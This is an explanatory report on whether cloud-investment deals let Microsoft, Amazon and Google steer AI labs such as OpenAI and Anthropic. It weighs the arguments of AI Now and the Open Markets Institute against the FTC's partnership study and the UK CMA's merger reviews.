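# Do cloud deals make AI labs dependent on Microsoft, Google and Amazon? The case made by AI Now and the Open Markets Institute

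## What AI Now and the Open Markets Institute argue

Training AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and then using them to answer each user's request, takes an enormous amount of calculation. The industry uses the word "compute" for both the chips, software and data centres that do this work and the amount of calculation they provide. Most AI companies do not own enough compute, so they rent it over the internet from cloud providers. The three largest are Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud).

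The frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, also take investment from the cloud providers that supply their computing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took its first investment from Microsoft in 2019 and made Azure its cloud. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took money from Google and then, in September 2023, from Amazon, and buys computing from both. Cloud providers can also bring the labs customers by selling access to the labs' models through platforms such as Amazon Bedrock.

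Two research groups that campaign against concentrated corporate power use these partnerships as a central example of it. The AI Now Institute, which combines research with advocacy, treats AI as a contest over power. In *A Roadmap for Action*, it lists control of infrastructure among the ways a few companies hoard that power. The Open Markets Institute, a non-profit, works on monopoly in general. In November 2023 the two groups held a joint event in Washington, where Alvaro Bedoya spoke as a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency. *The AI Supply Chain* (Iyer, 2023) reports him saying that big technology companies owned or controlled most of what AI needs, from chips to the products people use.

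Neither group numbers its premises, but the case has four steps:

1. Frontier models need compute, and compute is scarce.
2. Only a few companies can supply it.
3. Those companies also invest in the labs and compete with them.
4. They can therefore steer the labs.

Most of the evidence that the two groups have published concerns scarcity and supply. Steering gets much less.

### Scarce compute, few sellers

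*Computational Power and AI*, by Vipra and Myers West, set out AI Now's technical case in September 2023. It traces the demand for compute to deep learning, which trains layered networks on vast amounts of data. Researchers had found that these models generally improve as they get larger. Before about 2010, the compute used for AI models doubled roughly every 21 months. After that it doubled in under six months, though for the very largest models since 2015, doubling took closer to ten months.

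Training also became more expensive. Vipra and Myers West estimate that the final training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost between $500,000 and $4.6 million. They thought the total for GPT-4, three years later, was probably above $100 million, because developers also use compute for trial and error before the final run. Once a model is in use, a single answer costs very little, but hundreds of millions of answers can cost more than the training did.

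Labs also could not always get the hardware they needed, even when they had the money. Frontier training relied on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out many calculations in parallel, and in 2023 the chip designer Nvidia could not get enough of its best ones made. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that the company was so short of GPUs that it would prefer fewer people to use its product. Microsoft listed the availability of GPUs as a risk in its annual report and reportedly rationed hardware among its own teams. This slightly weakens the argument, because a shortage that affects Microsoft gives Nvidia at least as much power as it gives the cloud providers.

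It also describes conditions in 2023. Von Thun and Hanley (2024), in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a report that the Open Markets Institute produced with support from the Mozilla Foundation, acknowledged that the chip shortages had started to ease. The premise can still hold if cost now keeps labs dependent as the shortages did. Von Thun and Hanley also argue that training and hosting large models is so expensive that an independent start-up can hardly survive without an outside sponsor.

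Vipra and Myers West put AWS's share of the cloud market at 32 percent in the first quarter of 2023, Azure's at 23 percent and Google Cloud's at 10 percent. The Open Markets Institute has used the same rough total, two-thirds, in its reports ever since. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), an academic policy paper, lists investors at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz alongside both institutes among those worried about this concentration. But the two-thirds figure covers all cloud computing, including websites and company databases, so it is weaker evidence about the clusters of thousands of linked chips that train frontier models. Vipra and Myers West cite an estimate that only 325 to 1,400 of the world's data centres could host such a cluster, but they do not break down who owns those centres.

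The concentration affected start-ups most. According to Vipra and Myers West, a new company could enter the field only by obtaining cloud credits (free or discounted use of a provider's machines), striking some other deal with a large technology company, or building on somebody else's hosted model, which usually ran on one of the big clouds anyway. Providers offered promising labs deep discounts and sometimes took shares in them before they had a product to sell. The Dutch research group SOMO later examined the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups for *The real winners of the AI Race* and found that ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for infrastructure and nine sold their models through those companies' platforms. This is decent evidence of reliance on the three as a group, but it doesn't show how many of the ten could switch from one provider to another.

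Vipra and Myers West themselves report the best counter-example. Nvidia did not want to depend on three giant customers that were all designing their own chips, so it steered scarce H100s, then its best chip, towards smaller clouds. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, got early access in November 2022. Nvidia also invested $100 million in the company, which later borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips, and in 2023 Microsoft signed a deal potentially worth billions to rent CoreWeave's GPUs. Oracle, with about 5 percent of the cloud market, was also winning AI start-ups because its computing was cheaper and faster and because it did not compete with them. Newcomers could therefore enter the market even when chips were scarcest, though CoreWeave did so because Nvidia, its supplier, wanted it there.

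In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote about CoreWeave again and drew the opposite conclusion. Documents from the company's stock-market listing had revealed heavy debts and an almost complete dependence on Microsoft and other large technology companies for its sales. This is a fair warning that CoreWeave might not last. But a lab that wants to leave Azure needs a supplier that will rent it chips, and CoreWeave has good reason to do so because it relies too heavily on Microsoft.

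### Suppliers with a stake in the labs

The institutes' sharper complaint is that the labs' suppliers also compete with them and invest in them. If concentrated supply were the only problem, the labs would be ordinary customers of an uncompetitive industry, much as airlines are customers of Boeing and Airbus. According to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, different companies laid the networks and built the websites during the dot-com boom. Google now designs chips, rents out computing, develops its own frontier models and puts them into its own products. It also owns part of Anthropic.

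AI labs accepted cloud companies' money because they needed compute. Vipra and Myers West argue that OpenAI turned from a non-profit into a for-profit partnership because it needed compute and had limited cash after Elon Musk left. DeepMind, a British lab, made the same trade but went further, selling itself to Google in 2014. The Open Markets Institute is more specific about what the cloud companies got in return. When Amazon announced its investment in Anthropic, von Thun (2023) pointed out in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* that under the terms, Anthropic would build its models on Amazon's cloud and Amazon's own chips, and Amazon's engineers would have privileged access to the results.

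Von Thun and Hanley expect such ties to weaken competition, because OpenAI would hesitate to challenge the company that funds it and Microsoft would be reluctant to build frontier models to compete with a lab it had put billions into. They see an early sign in Microsoft's decision to retire its voice assistant, Cortana, after launching Copilot on OpenAI's technology. The prediction about Microsoft looks doubtful, since by 2025 the AI Now Institute was itself describing a new division, Microsoft AI, as a competing arm that developed Microsoft's own consumer products.

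Von Thun and Hanley also worry about cloud providers' role as sellers of AI models. They argue that little prevents Amazon from using Bedrock to favor its own models, or those of a lab it has invested in, over others. If that happened, Anthropic would be among those to benefit. Labs without a cloud provider as an investor would be harmed, which would give them a reason to seek one.

### From supply to steering

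Only the Open Markets Institute says outright that these deals let cloud companies steer AI labs. Von Thun and Hanley write that Microsoft's equity stake in OpenAI, which press reports put at close to half, and its large share of the lab's profits gave it an "unparalleled ability to shape" OpenAI's commercial strategy, research priorities and even daily business decisions. They give no example of a decision that Microsoft shaped. They also concede that the precise nature of many of these deals "remains opaque" and that exclusivity terms, which make one provider the only permitted supplier or distributor, varied a good deal. In 2024 OpenAI had to use Azure, while Anthropic did not appear to be under a similar restriction with Amazon.

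A cloud provider could control a lab without giving orders if it could threaten to slow down or switch off the lab's computing. Von Thun and Hanley raise this possibility but admit that it remains to be seen whether providers will behave that way. Their nearest precedent is Microsoft's reported threat in 2023 to withhold its search index from rival search engines that used it to build AI services. The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) adds a case in which a cloud provider did cut off a customer. Amazon suspended Parler, a right-wing social network, from AWS in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler, however, had few allies and little bargaining power, whereas OpenAI was paying more than $1 billion a year for Microsoft's services by 2025, revenue that Microsoft would be more reluctant to lose.

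AI Now argues that cloud providers can steer AI research without giving orders or making threats. The providers have spent huge sums on data centres that pay off only if customers use them, and Vipra and Myers West argue that this gives them a strong incentive to keep research focused on ever larger models. The two researchers draw on the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of the "hardware lottery", in which a line of research can win because it suits the available hardware, whatever its other merits. This is a persuasive account of who benefits from large models. But Vipra and Myers West also give a simpler reason for building them, which is that larger models tend to be more capable, and an independent lab would have that reason too.

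In 2023, AI Now and the Open Markets Institute doubted that labs could escape dependence on the cloud companies by using less compute. OpenAI had estimated that a 2012 model took 44 times less compute to train by 2020, yet the largest models kept growing. Smaller models trained on larger models' answers seemed to copy their style but not their ability.

Vipra and Myers West also claim that concentration pushes companies to release AI products before they are ready. They argue that cloud providers race to commercialise AI to keep a first-mover advantage and lock customers into their own systems. They cite an earlier AI Now submission for this race, and do not compare the big companies' releases with anyone else's. If Microsoft and Google rush out products because they fear each other as rivals, there is good reason to worry about their incentives, but this is rather weak evidence that either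 of them controls a lab.

By 2025 AI Now was moving towards an argument that barely depended on cloud companies steering the labs. It argued that these companies profit whichever lab wins, because somebody has to pay for the computing behind every chatbot answer. They gain from controlling the supply if compute stays scarce, and they also gain if it gets cheaper. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost, and share prices had fallen sharply. AI Now responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently often increases total use of it. Cheaper AI would therefore lead people to use more of it, and the cloud providers would run it at lower cost. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also had data, skilled staff and established routes to customers that Oracle and CoreWeave lacked.

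A weakness of this argument is that it is hard to think of a result that would count against it. The providers could still lose money, for instance by building data centres for demand that never comes. That is a real possibility if, as AI Now says, AI is a speculative industry without a clear business model. AI Now answers that companies this rich can absorb the losses, which may be true. But a company that profits whoever wins also has less reason to tell any one lab what to do.

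By then, AI Now had also changed its account of Microsoft and OpenAI. It described a shift from exclusivity to "mutual dependence", in which Microsoft could hold up OpenAI's plans to restructure as a for-profit company, while OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to its most advanced technology.

### What they would do about it

The Open Markets Institute asks for more than AI Now does, partly because it worries about more harms. Its *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) connects the control of AI to misinformation, the decline of journalism, the exploitation of workers and the fragility of a society that relies on a handful of systems. In May 2025, the institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* extended the case to the cloud as a whole, on which hospitals, banks and armed forces also rely. The two groups' proposals still overlap a good deal.

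| Remedy | AI Now, in Vipra and Myers West | Open Markets Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking or reversing deals | Intervene early against mergers, with an eye to unconventional arrangements; no call to undo existing partnerships | Reverse existing deals and block similar ones (2023); nullify exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition (2024) |
| Separating cloud from AI | Separate cloud from AI model development, and also from chip design | Separate cloud from the largest platforms (2023); make the dominant companies sell their cloud businesses (2025) |
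| Non-discrimination rules | Equal treatment of customers by compute providers; marketplace rules for platforms such as Bedrock | Ban discrimination by powerful platforms (2023); fair access to compute for all customers (2024) |
| Regulating cloud as a utility | Not proposed as such, though "common carrier" duties come close | Proposed since 2023; by 2025 with a dedicated regulator, audits and stress tests |

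A common carrier is a business, such as a telephone company, that must serve all customers on fair and equal terms. Utility regulation goes further and puts a public regulator in charge of how the service is run, as with electricity. Von Thun and Hanley note that applying common-carrier law to companies like Google and Microsoft is untested in the United States. They prefer breaking companies up to policing their conduct, because dominant firms evade conduct rules and regulators struggle to monitor them. In 2013, for example, Microsoft had to pay €561 million for breaking a promise to show European users a choice of browsers. AI Now Institute (2023) leaned the same way, asking the FTC to explore structural measures aimed at the largest cloud companies and their AI models. People at the Open Markets Institute differed somewhat over what should come first. By the institute's own account of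 the November 2023 event, its director, Barry Lynn, wanted non-discrimination rules as the groundwork for everything else, while von Thun argued for structural separation.

These remedies suit different kinds of dependence, which the institutes rarely distinguish. Undoing Microsoft's deal with OpenAI would help if the problem is Microsoft's particular hold on OpenAI. But if every lab has to get its compute from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, OpenAI would still depend on the same three companies, and would have less money. In that case, equal-treatment rules or a utility regulator would help more. Separation would address a conflict of interest, since an independent Azure would have no AI products of its own to favour, but it could still charge high prices. If labs can already move freely between providers, all of these measures would do much less for them.

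The published case does least to exclude the last possibility, that a lab needs scarce compute, buys it from one of three companies and has the same company as a large shareholder, but still makes its own decisions. Whether it does depends on which decisions need the investor's consent, what the contract forbids, and how much money, time and engineering work it would take to move elsewhere. The institutes could see little of this from outside, and what they could see was ambiguous. Google Cloud was Anthropic's preferred provider in 2023 until Amazon made a much larger investment, so a lab supposedly short of options had two of the three big providers putting money into it within a year. *Cloud service-AI partnerships* (Weber and Levesque, 2025) opens with a quotation that makes the contrary prediction, that AI may be the most serious challenge to the large technology companies since they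 became dominant. Scarce chips and a concentrated cloud market are compatible with both this prediction and the institutes' own. Choosing between the two would require the contracts and evidence of what the labs could do without those contracts.

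## What the companies' own documents showed the FTC

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency compel companies to answer questions and hand over documents for a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), OpenAI and Anthropic about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, and evidence of how far each cloud company influenced its partner's decisions, including pricing, product launches and hiring.

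The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the FTC's technology staff reported what they had learned in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published on 17 January 2025. The staff did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally. They also did not try to measure the effect on competition, which would have required evidence from other companies in the market.

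The FTC staff also had to protect trade secrets. When they name companies, they mostly repeat what was already public. They usually cite the confidential documents as evidence about "at least one" partnership, and redactions hide many of the details, so readers often can't tell which lab a term binds. But two of the three partnerships are Anthropic's, so any term that the staff found in "multiple" partnerships must apply to Anthropic's deal with Amazon, with Google or with both.

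### What the cloud providers got

The deals gave the providers large financial interests in the labs and a share of some of their revenue. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, up to a reported cap of $92 billion, but the FTC staff knew of no public statement of exactly what it owned. Amazon and Google held only non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports that the staff cite. An investor without votes can still have leverage, because a lab that expects to need billions of dollars more has good reason to keep its current investor happy. Some of the companies' documents treated a full takeover of a lab by its provider as a possibility, although others showed less interest in one.

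At least one partnership let the provider's senior executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions, which gives an investor time to object before they are final. Citing public sources, the FTC staff report that Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024 and that Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards at once for more than three years. The staff name no other company here. These rights and board ties are the study's closest support for the Open Markets Institute's claim that Microsoft could shape OpenAI's daily business decisions, but they fall well short of establishing it. The staff noted that providers had used their rights to differing extents. They published no example of a provider overruling a lab, though the redactions could conceal one.

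Exclusivity gives a cloud provider more leverage, because the lab cannot turn to another cloud when its provider runs short of chips or charges too much. The main example is OpenAI's obligation to use Azure, which Microsoft and OpenAI loosened in January 2025.

The documents also showed that a "parity" term effectively required at least one unnamed lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those it sold directly. The lab could not release a new model through its own service first, or keep a much better version for its own customers. One cloud provider had also sought equal treatment on features, pricing, marketing and the pay of sales staff. A lab that wants to rely less on a cloud company's platform needs its own customers, and this term takes away the easiest way to attract them. At least two partnerships, and therefore at least one of Anthropic's, also limited the lab's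 freedom to share the benefits of the deal with other cloud companies.

Multiple partnerships also gave the provider access to some of the lab's core technology, such as its models, training methods or source code, and in certain cases the right to test or sell it. Microsoft is again the public example. In November 2023, during a crisis on OpenAI's board, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to carry on the work. A lab's best threat against its provider is to take its technology to another one, and that threat is much weaker if the first provider can keep a copy.

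The providers had different plans for this access. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. But at one provider, executives agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to pay for generative AI twice. Von Thun and Hanley had predicted that kind of reluctance to pay twice, but it also leaves the provider relying on the lab.

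At least one provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. A supplier that knows how much money its customer has is in a good position to set prices, and one that also sells AI models can see which products are worth copying. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could join teams at the other and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. The FTC staff do not name any of these partnerships.

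The companies advertised their joint chip design, by contrast. Anthropic was working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designers, on future versions of the Trainium chip, and OpenAI helped Microsoft refine its Maia chip. The lab gets hardware that suits its models, and the better the fit, the more it loses by leaving. The providers also needed the labs for this work. One wanted to ensure that a major lab was not training only on a competitor's chips, and one valued its partner as a "multi-year crystal ball" for what AI infrastructure would soon require.

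### Circular spending

The labs also promised to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud. The staff call this circular spending. The public figures, as they stood in January 2025, were these:

| Partnership | Investment | Lab's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment that came with the latest $4 billion |
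| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had therefore promised to spend at least $450 million more with Google than Google was investing. It had promised its two investors at least $7 billion in total spending, against investments of $10.55 billion. For OpenAI, "billions" is too vague to calculate a ratio. Some of Microsoft's money may never have left the company, since Fortune (2024) quotes Nadella as saying that the investment came partly in the form of compute.

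In its first round with Anthropic, Amazon invested $4 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar's worth of computing costs Amazon 60 cents to provide. Amazon would get its $4 billion back and spend $2.4 billion providing the service, so it would have bought $4 billion of Anthropic shares for $2.4 billion, while an investor without a cloud business would have paid the full $4 billion.

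That bargain is worse than it looks when chips are scarce. If other customers would have rented the same machines at full price, Amazon gives up $4 billion of sales to serve Anthropic, and the discount on the shares disappears. The provider gains most when it would otherwise have had spare capacity, or when the lab's business helps justify building a data centre sooner.

A provider can still lose money. One wrote in an internal document that its losses would be limited because it would at least recover what it had spent on equipment if the lab could not raise more funds, and could rent the machines to others or use them itself if the lab defaulted. That seems right if the lab fails because a rival has a better model. The reasoning is much weaker if the lab fails because demand for AI has collapsed, since other customers would also be cutting back and the chips would be losing value. The provider's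 shares in the lab could also become worthless, whatever happened to the machines.

The FTC staff found signs that multiple companies saw a cloud provider's investment in an AI lab and the lab's cloud spending commitment as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. At least one cloud company has said publicly that the investment and the commitment were separate and that different teams handled them.

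A commitment to spend money with one cloud provider does not by itself stop a lab from using others. Anthropic had made commitments to two competing providers at once, and it could buy more than the minimum from either, subject to the contracts' other terms. Such a commitment restricts a lab most when its income is lower than expected, because it must then spend what it has with its existing providers even if another is cheaper.

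### How hard it would be to leave

A lab that moves to another cloud has to transfer its data, which providers may charge for, and adapt its systems to new machines. For example, OpenAI agreed in its 2019 deal with Microsoft to move its services to Azure, and the FTC staff concluded that it was still moving them in December 2020, 17 months after the deal.

This figure rests on very little evidence. The staff's only source is a note, "move to azure", that an engineer attached to a change in OpenAI's public code for GPT-2, a model from 2019. The engineer could have written it during a long and difficult migration, or while tidying up an old project after the important systems had moved. The note does not show how much the move cost or whether it delayed OpenAI's research.

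The evidence on chips is better. Amazon and Google rent out the AI chips they design but do not sell them, so a lab that builds its models around Amazon's Trainium or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) has to change both its chips and its cloud to leave. It would also have to rewrite the software that works directly with the chips, because Amazon's development kit runs only on Amazon's hardware. Nvidia's software, CUDA, ties a lab to Nvidia's chips just as tightly, but several clouds offer those chips, so the lab is freer to choose among clouds.

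By that standard, Anthropic was becoming more dependent on Amazon as the study ended. In November 2024, Amazon announced that AWS would be Anthropic's primary training partner and that Anthropic would use Amazon's chips to train and run its future models. Anthropic still had its partnership with Google, which limits that dependence, although a second supplier is most useful if the lab keeps its software working on both suppliers' systems.

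The FTC staff also considered whether the labs could have found these resources elsewhere. The cloud companies were by far the largest sources of money and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic, though not the only ones. That supports the institutes' claim that the labs depend on a few companies as a group. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if a lab had turned all three down, and the staff acknowledged that they did not know whether labs could get computing and capital without the deals' other terms.

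### What the labs got in return

The deals gave the labs much of the money and computing power they needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few investors could supply both that much money and the computers to spend it on.

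Some labs also paid much less for computing than advertised prices. Google publicly offered around 56 percent off certain AI machines for a three-year commitment, and the FTC staff found that some partner discounts were significantly larger than certain public ones. The staff did not study the discounts other big customers negotiate privately, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the partnership. Microsoft also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, which it described in 2020 as one of the five most powerful publicly known in the world.

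Besides supplying hardware, the providers had their engineers meet regularly with the labs to fix technical problems, a service an ordinary customer might have had to pay extra for. The labs also wanted to reach the providers' customers, which Anthropic could do through Bedrock and OpenAI through Microsoft's search engine and office software. According to one of the companies, one lab intended to prioritize a provider's platform over its own direct service. A parity term would have been less of a burden for a lab that had chosen to sell that way.

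Labs without such a partner probably lost the most. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been dependent on the cloud companies, but they were among the first to get GPUs when supply was short. In 2023 one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs in short bursts and could not commit to long contracts. In another internal document, a provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, which encouraged hoarding.

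### Disagreement over the findings

All five FTC commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships could lock labs in, deprive start-ups of key resources and expose sensitive information. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, accepted the facts but objected to Section 5 of the report, which discussed possible harms.

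Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a study that covered three partnerships and was finished within a year could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about those partnerships. He told readers to skip Section 5 or treat it with great scepticism. But he also wrote that AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the cloud companies' dominance, and he wanted the FTC to make sure that they did not control AI companies to weaken that challenge.

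In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared his objection but thought the staff had left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft played significant roles in shaping AI products and markets. She suggested that a future study might look for contract terms that restrict free speech.

Ferguson advised readers to skip Section 5, and he was right about its predictions. They are full of "could" and "might", and the staff had no evidence from the companies that would have suffered the harms. But the section also contains the internal complaints about hoarding and the start-ups that a provider could not serve, which are some of the best documentary evidence in the study.

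Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a free-market think tank, went further in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, arguing that the agency had found nothing disturbing and that its staff seemed to be distancing themselves from Khan. His evidence of healthy competition was Google's plan to reach 500 million users with its Gemini chatbot and the $178 billion in venture capital that US companies raised in 2024. He has a point, since a year of access to confidential documents produced no published case of a provider abusing its position. But the staff had ruled out judging legality from the start, so the lack of a verdict doesn't clear the providers. Google is also one of the three cloud providers, so its competition with ChatGPT shows that OpenAI has a strong rival but little about whether OpenAI or Anthropic could manage without a cloud partner.

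### What the FTC has done since

The FTC has since examined part of this subject in an investigation of Microsoft. Khan approved a formal demand for information in late 2024, and Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025) reported in *Trump’s FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* that the agency continued the investigation after Ferguson replaced her as chair. About a third of the questions concerned AI. The agency was examining whether Microsoft had removed a potential competitor by cutting its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, and whether the companies had structured the deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation. Microsoft said it was cooperating. According to Fortune (2024), it had not reported the deal to the agency because the investment did not amount to control.

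In early 2026 the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). These mainly concerned Microsoft's ordinary business customers, specifically whether its licences made Windows and Office harder to use on other clouds and whether it bundled AI into them unfairly. Microsoft told Feiner (2026), in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, that its practices promoted competition, and it cited Google's 63 percent annual growth as proof that the cloud market was competitive. Feiner noted that the FTC's two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, could quietly drop the matter.

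By early December 2026 the FTC had not announced a complaint against Microsoft. It had meanwhile opened an investigation that covered OpenAI and Anthropic, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation concerned the potential dangers of their technology. Two weeks later, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) described the subpoenas, which concerned safety incidents and harm to consumers.

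## How the UK regulator tested whether cloud companies control the labs

The FTC's staff described the partnerships but did not rule on their overall effect. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, had to decide whether the cloud companies had gained some control over the labs, because it can investigate a deal only if one company has gained such control over another. Between December 2023 and March 2025, it examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic.

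UK law recognises three levels of control:

- Material influence is the lowest. The investor can influence the company's policy, for instance by vetoing some proposals, but cannot decide it.
- De facto control means that the investor can determine the company's policy without holding a controlling stake.
- A controlling interest gives the investor full legal control.

"Policy" here covers a company's strategy and how it behaves in its markets. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), there is no "bright line" between the lower two levels, so the regulator considers how a relationship works in practice as well as votes and board seats.

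The CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral did not qualify for review. But it said that a deal to supply a lab's computing or distribute its models could also give a cloud provider material influence, if the lab became so dependent that the provider could influence its commercial policy. This is very close to the institutes' argument, but the CMA has to find that the dependence gives the provider influence over what the lab does, which the institutes mostly assumed.

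Before the CMA can consider whether a deal harms competition, it must find what the law calls a relevant merger situation. The investor must have acquired one of the three levels of control, or moved up from one to the next. The deal must also be significant enough in the UK, either because the target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold (£70 million when the CMA decided the Anthropic cases) or because the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service. The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation. Because the law covers changes in control, the CMA cannot use it against an investor that gained a great deal of influence years ago and has kept it since.

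### Altman's dismissal and return

In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When Microsoft briefed it on a new agreement in February 2023, the CMA reasoned that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and that the new terms had not changed this. Each judgement looks sensible on its own, but together they meant that the CMA never carried out a merger review of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. It could act only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control.

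In November 2023 it looked as if Microsoft might have gained control of OpenAI. A non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and its six board members were Sam Altman, two other executives and three outsiders. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to run a new AI lab. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and the next morning Microsoft confirmed that it would hire anyone who left. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change.

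The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023 and spent the next 15 months gathering evidence, including internal documents from both companies. The formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, according to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was an "influential actor, rather than a driver" of the crisis. The board had not consulted Microsoft about dismissing Altman, gave it less than an hour's notice of the announcement, and acted for reasons unrelated to the partnership. Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the board. It commented on the proposed new directors only through Altman, and its role in choosing them was not decisive. But the CMA thought Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's support.

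A company that controlled OpenAI would hardly have found out so late that its chief executive was going. What Microsoft had was somewhere for OpenAI's staff to go and, as Nadella pointed out at the time, the means to carry on their work. That is considerable power over a board, but it worked because the staff already wanted Altman back. It is much less clear that Microsoft could have used it to get something they opposed. (In 2024 Microsoft did hire staff from another lab, Inflection, and the CMA reviewed that deal as a merger and cleared it.)

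### Money, computing and technology

Microsoft's formal rights were modest given that it was OpenAI's largest investor. Its voting rights generally covered the usual protections for a financial investor, it had no board seat, and it had never used an earlier right to appoint a director. But the internal documents recorded regular contact between the two companies' senior managers, and instances of Microsoft using its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA redacted nearly all the details.

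One of the investor protections gave Microsoft more leverage than the name suggests. OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, so that it could raise money on more conventional terms. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position over the restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA thought the way Microsoft might have used this protection was consistent with a high degree of influence. This supports AI Now's later account that Microsoft could hold up OpenAI's plans.

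In October 2024 OpenAI also raised $6.6 billion from Microsoft and other investors, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks. The CMA accepted that this had made OpenAI less financially dependent on Microsoft.

Compute gave Microsoft more direct influence over OpenAI. For several years Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier, and the CMA found that this let it put significant pressure on OpenAI, which might make the lab less inclined to act independently. An action by Microsoft, which the CMA redacted, had already affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

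On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced looser terms:

- For new computing capacity, Microsoft would have a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer it the business first, but could buy whatever Microsoft did not supply from somebody else.
- OpenAI could build additional capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training. This waiver allowed it to pursue Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States.
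- Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build its models into their own software.

OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy from Azure. The CMA concluded that the changes reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, but had important limits. For example, OpenAI could now train a model on another company's machines, but it still had to serve its API customers from Microsoft's. The CMA found that even under the new terms, Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

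Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions that included technology related to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). OpenAI kept the right to use and sell its own technology, subject to restrictions. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently built its product on OpenAI's API instead.

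Von Thun and Hanley lacked an example of Microsoft shaping a decision by OpenAI. This case is the closest to one on the public record, but it falls short because the CMA does not say publicly that Microsoft blocked the collaboration. Another case from the same months is evidence against such influence. Apple approached OpenAI about building ChatGPT into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content in the end for OpenAI to make the deal.

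### What Microsoft and OpenAI told the CMA

Microsoft accepted during the investigation that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but it denied having de facto control. It cited the Apple deal and the August 2023 launch of ChatGPT Enterprise, which it said was aimed at Microsoft's own business customers. After the January changes, it added that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute "in practice". These are good arguments against control. Admitting influence carried little risk for Microsoft, because the CMA could no longer act on influence acquired in 2019.

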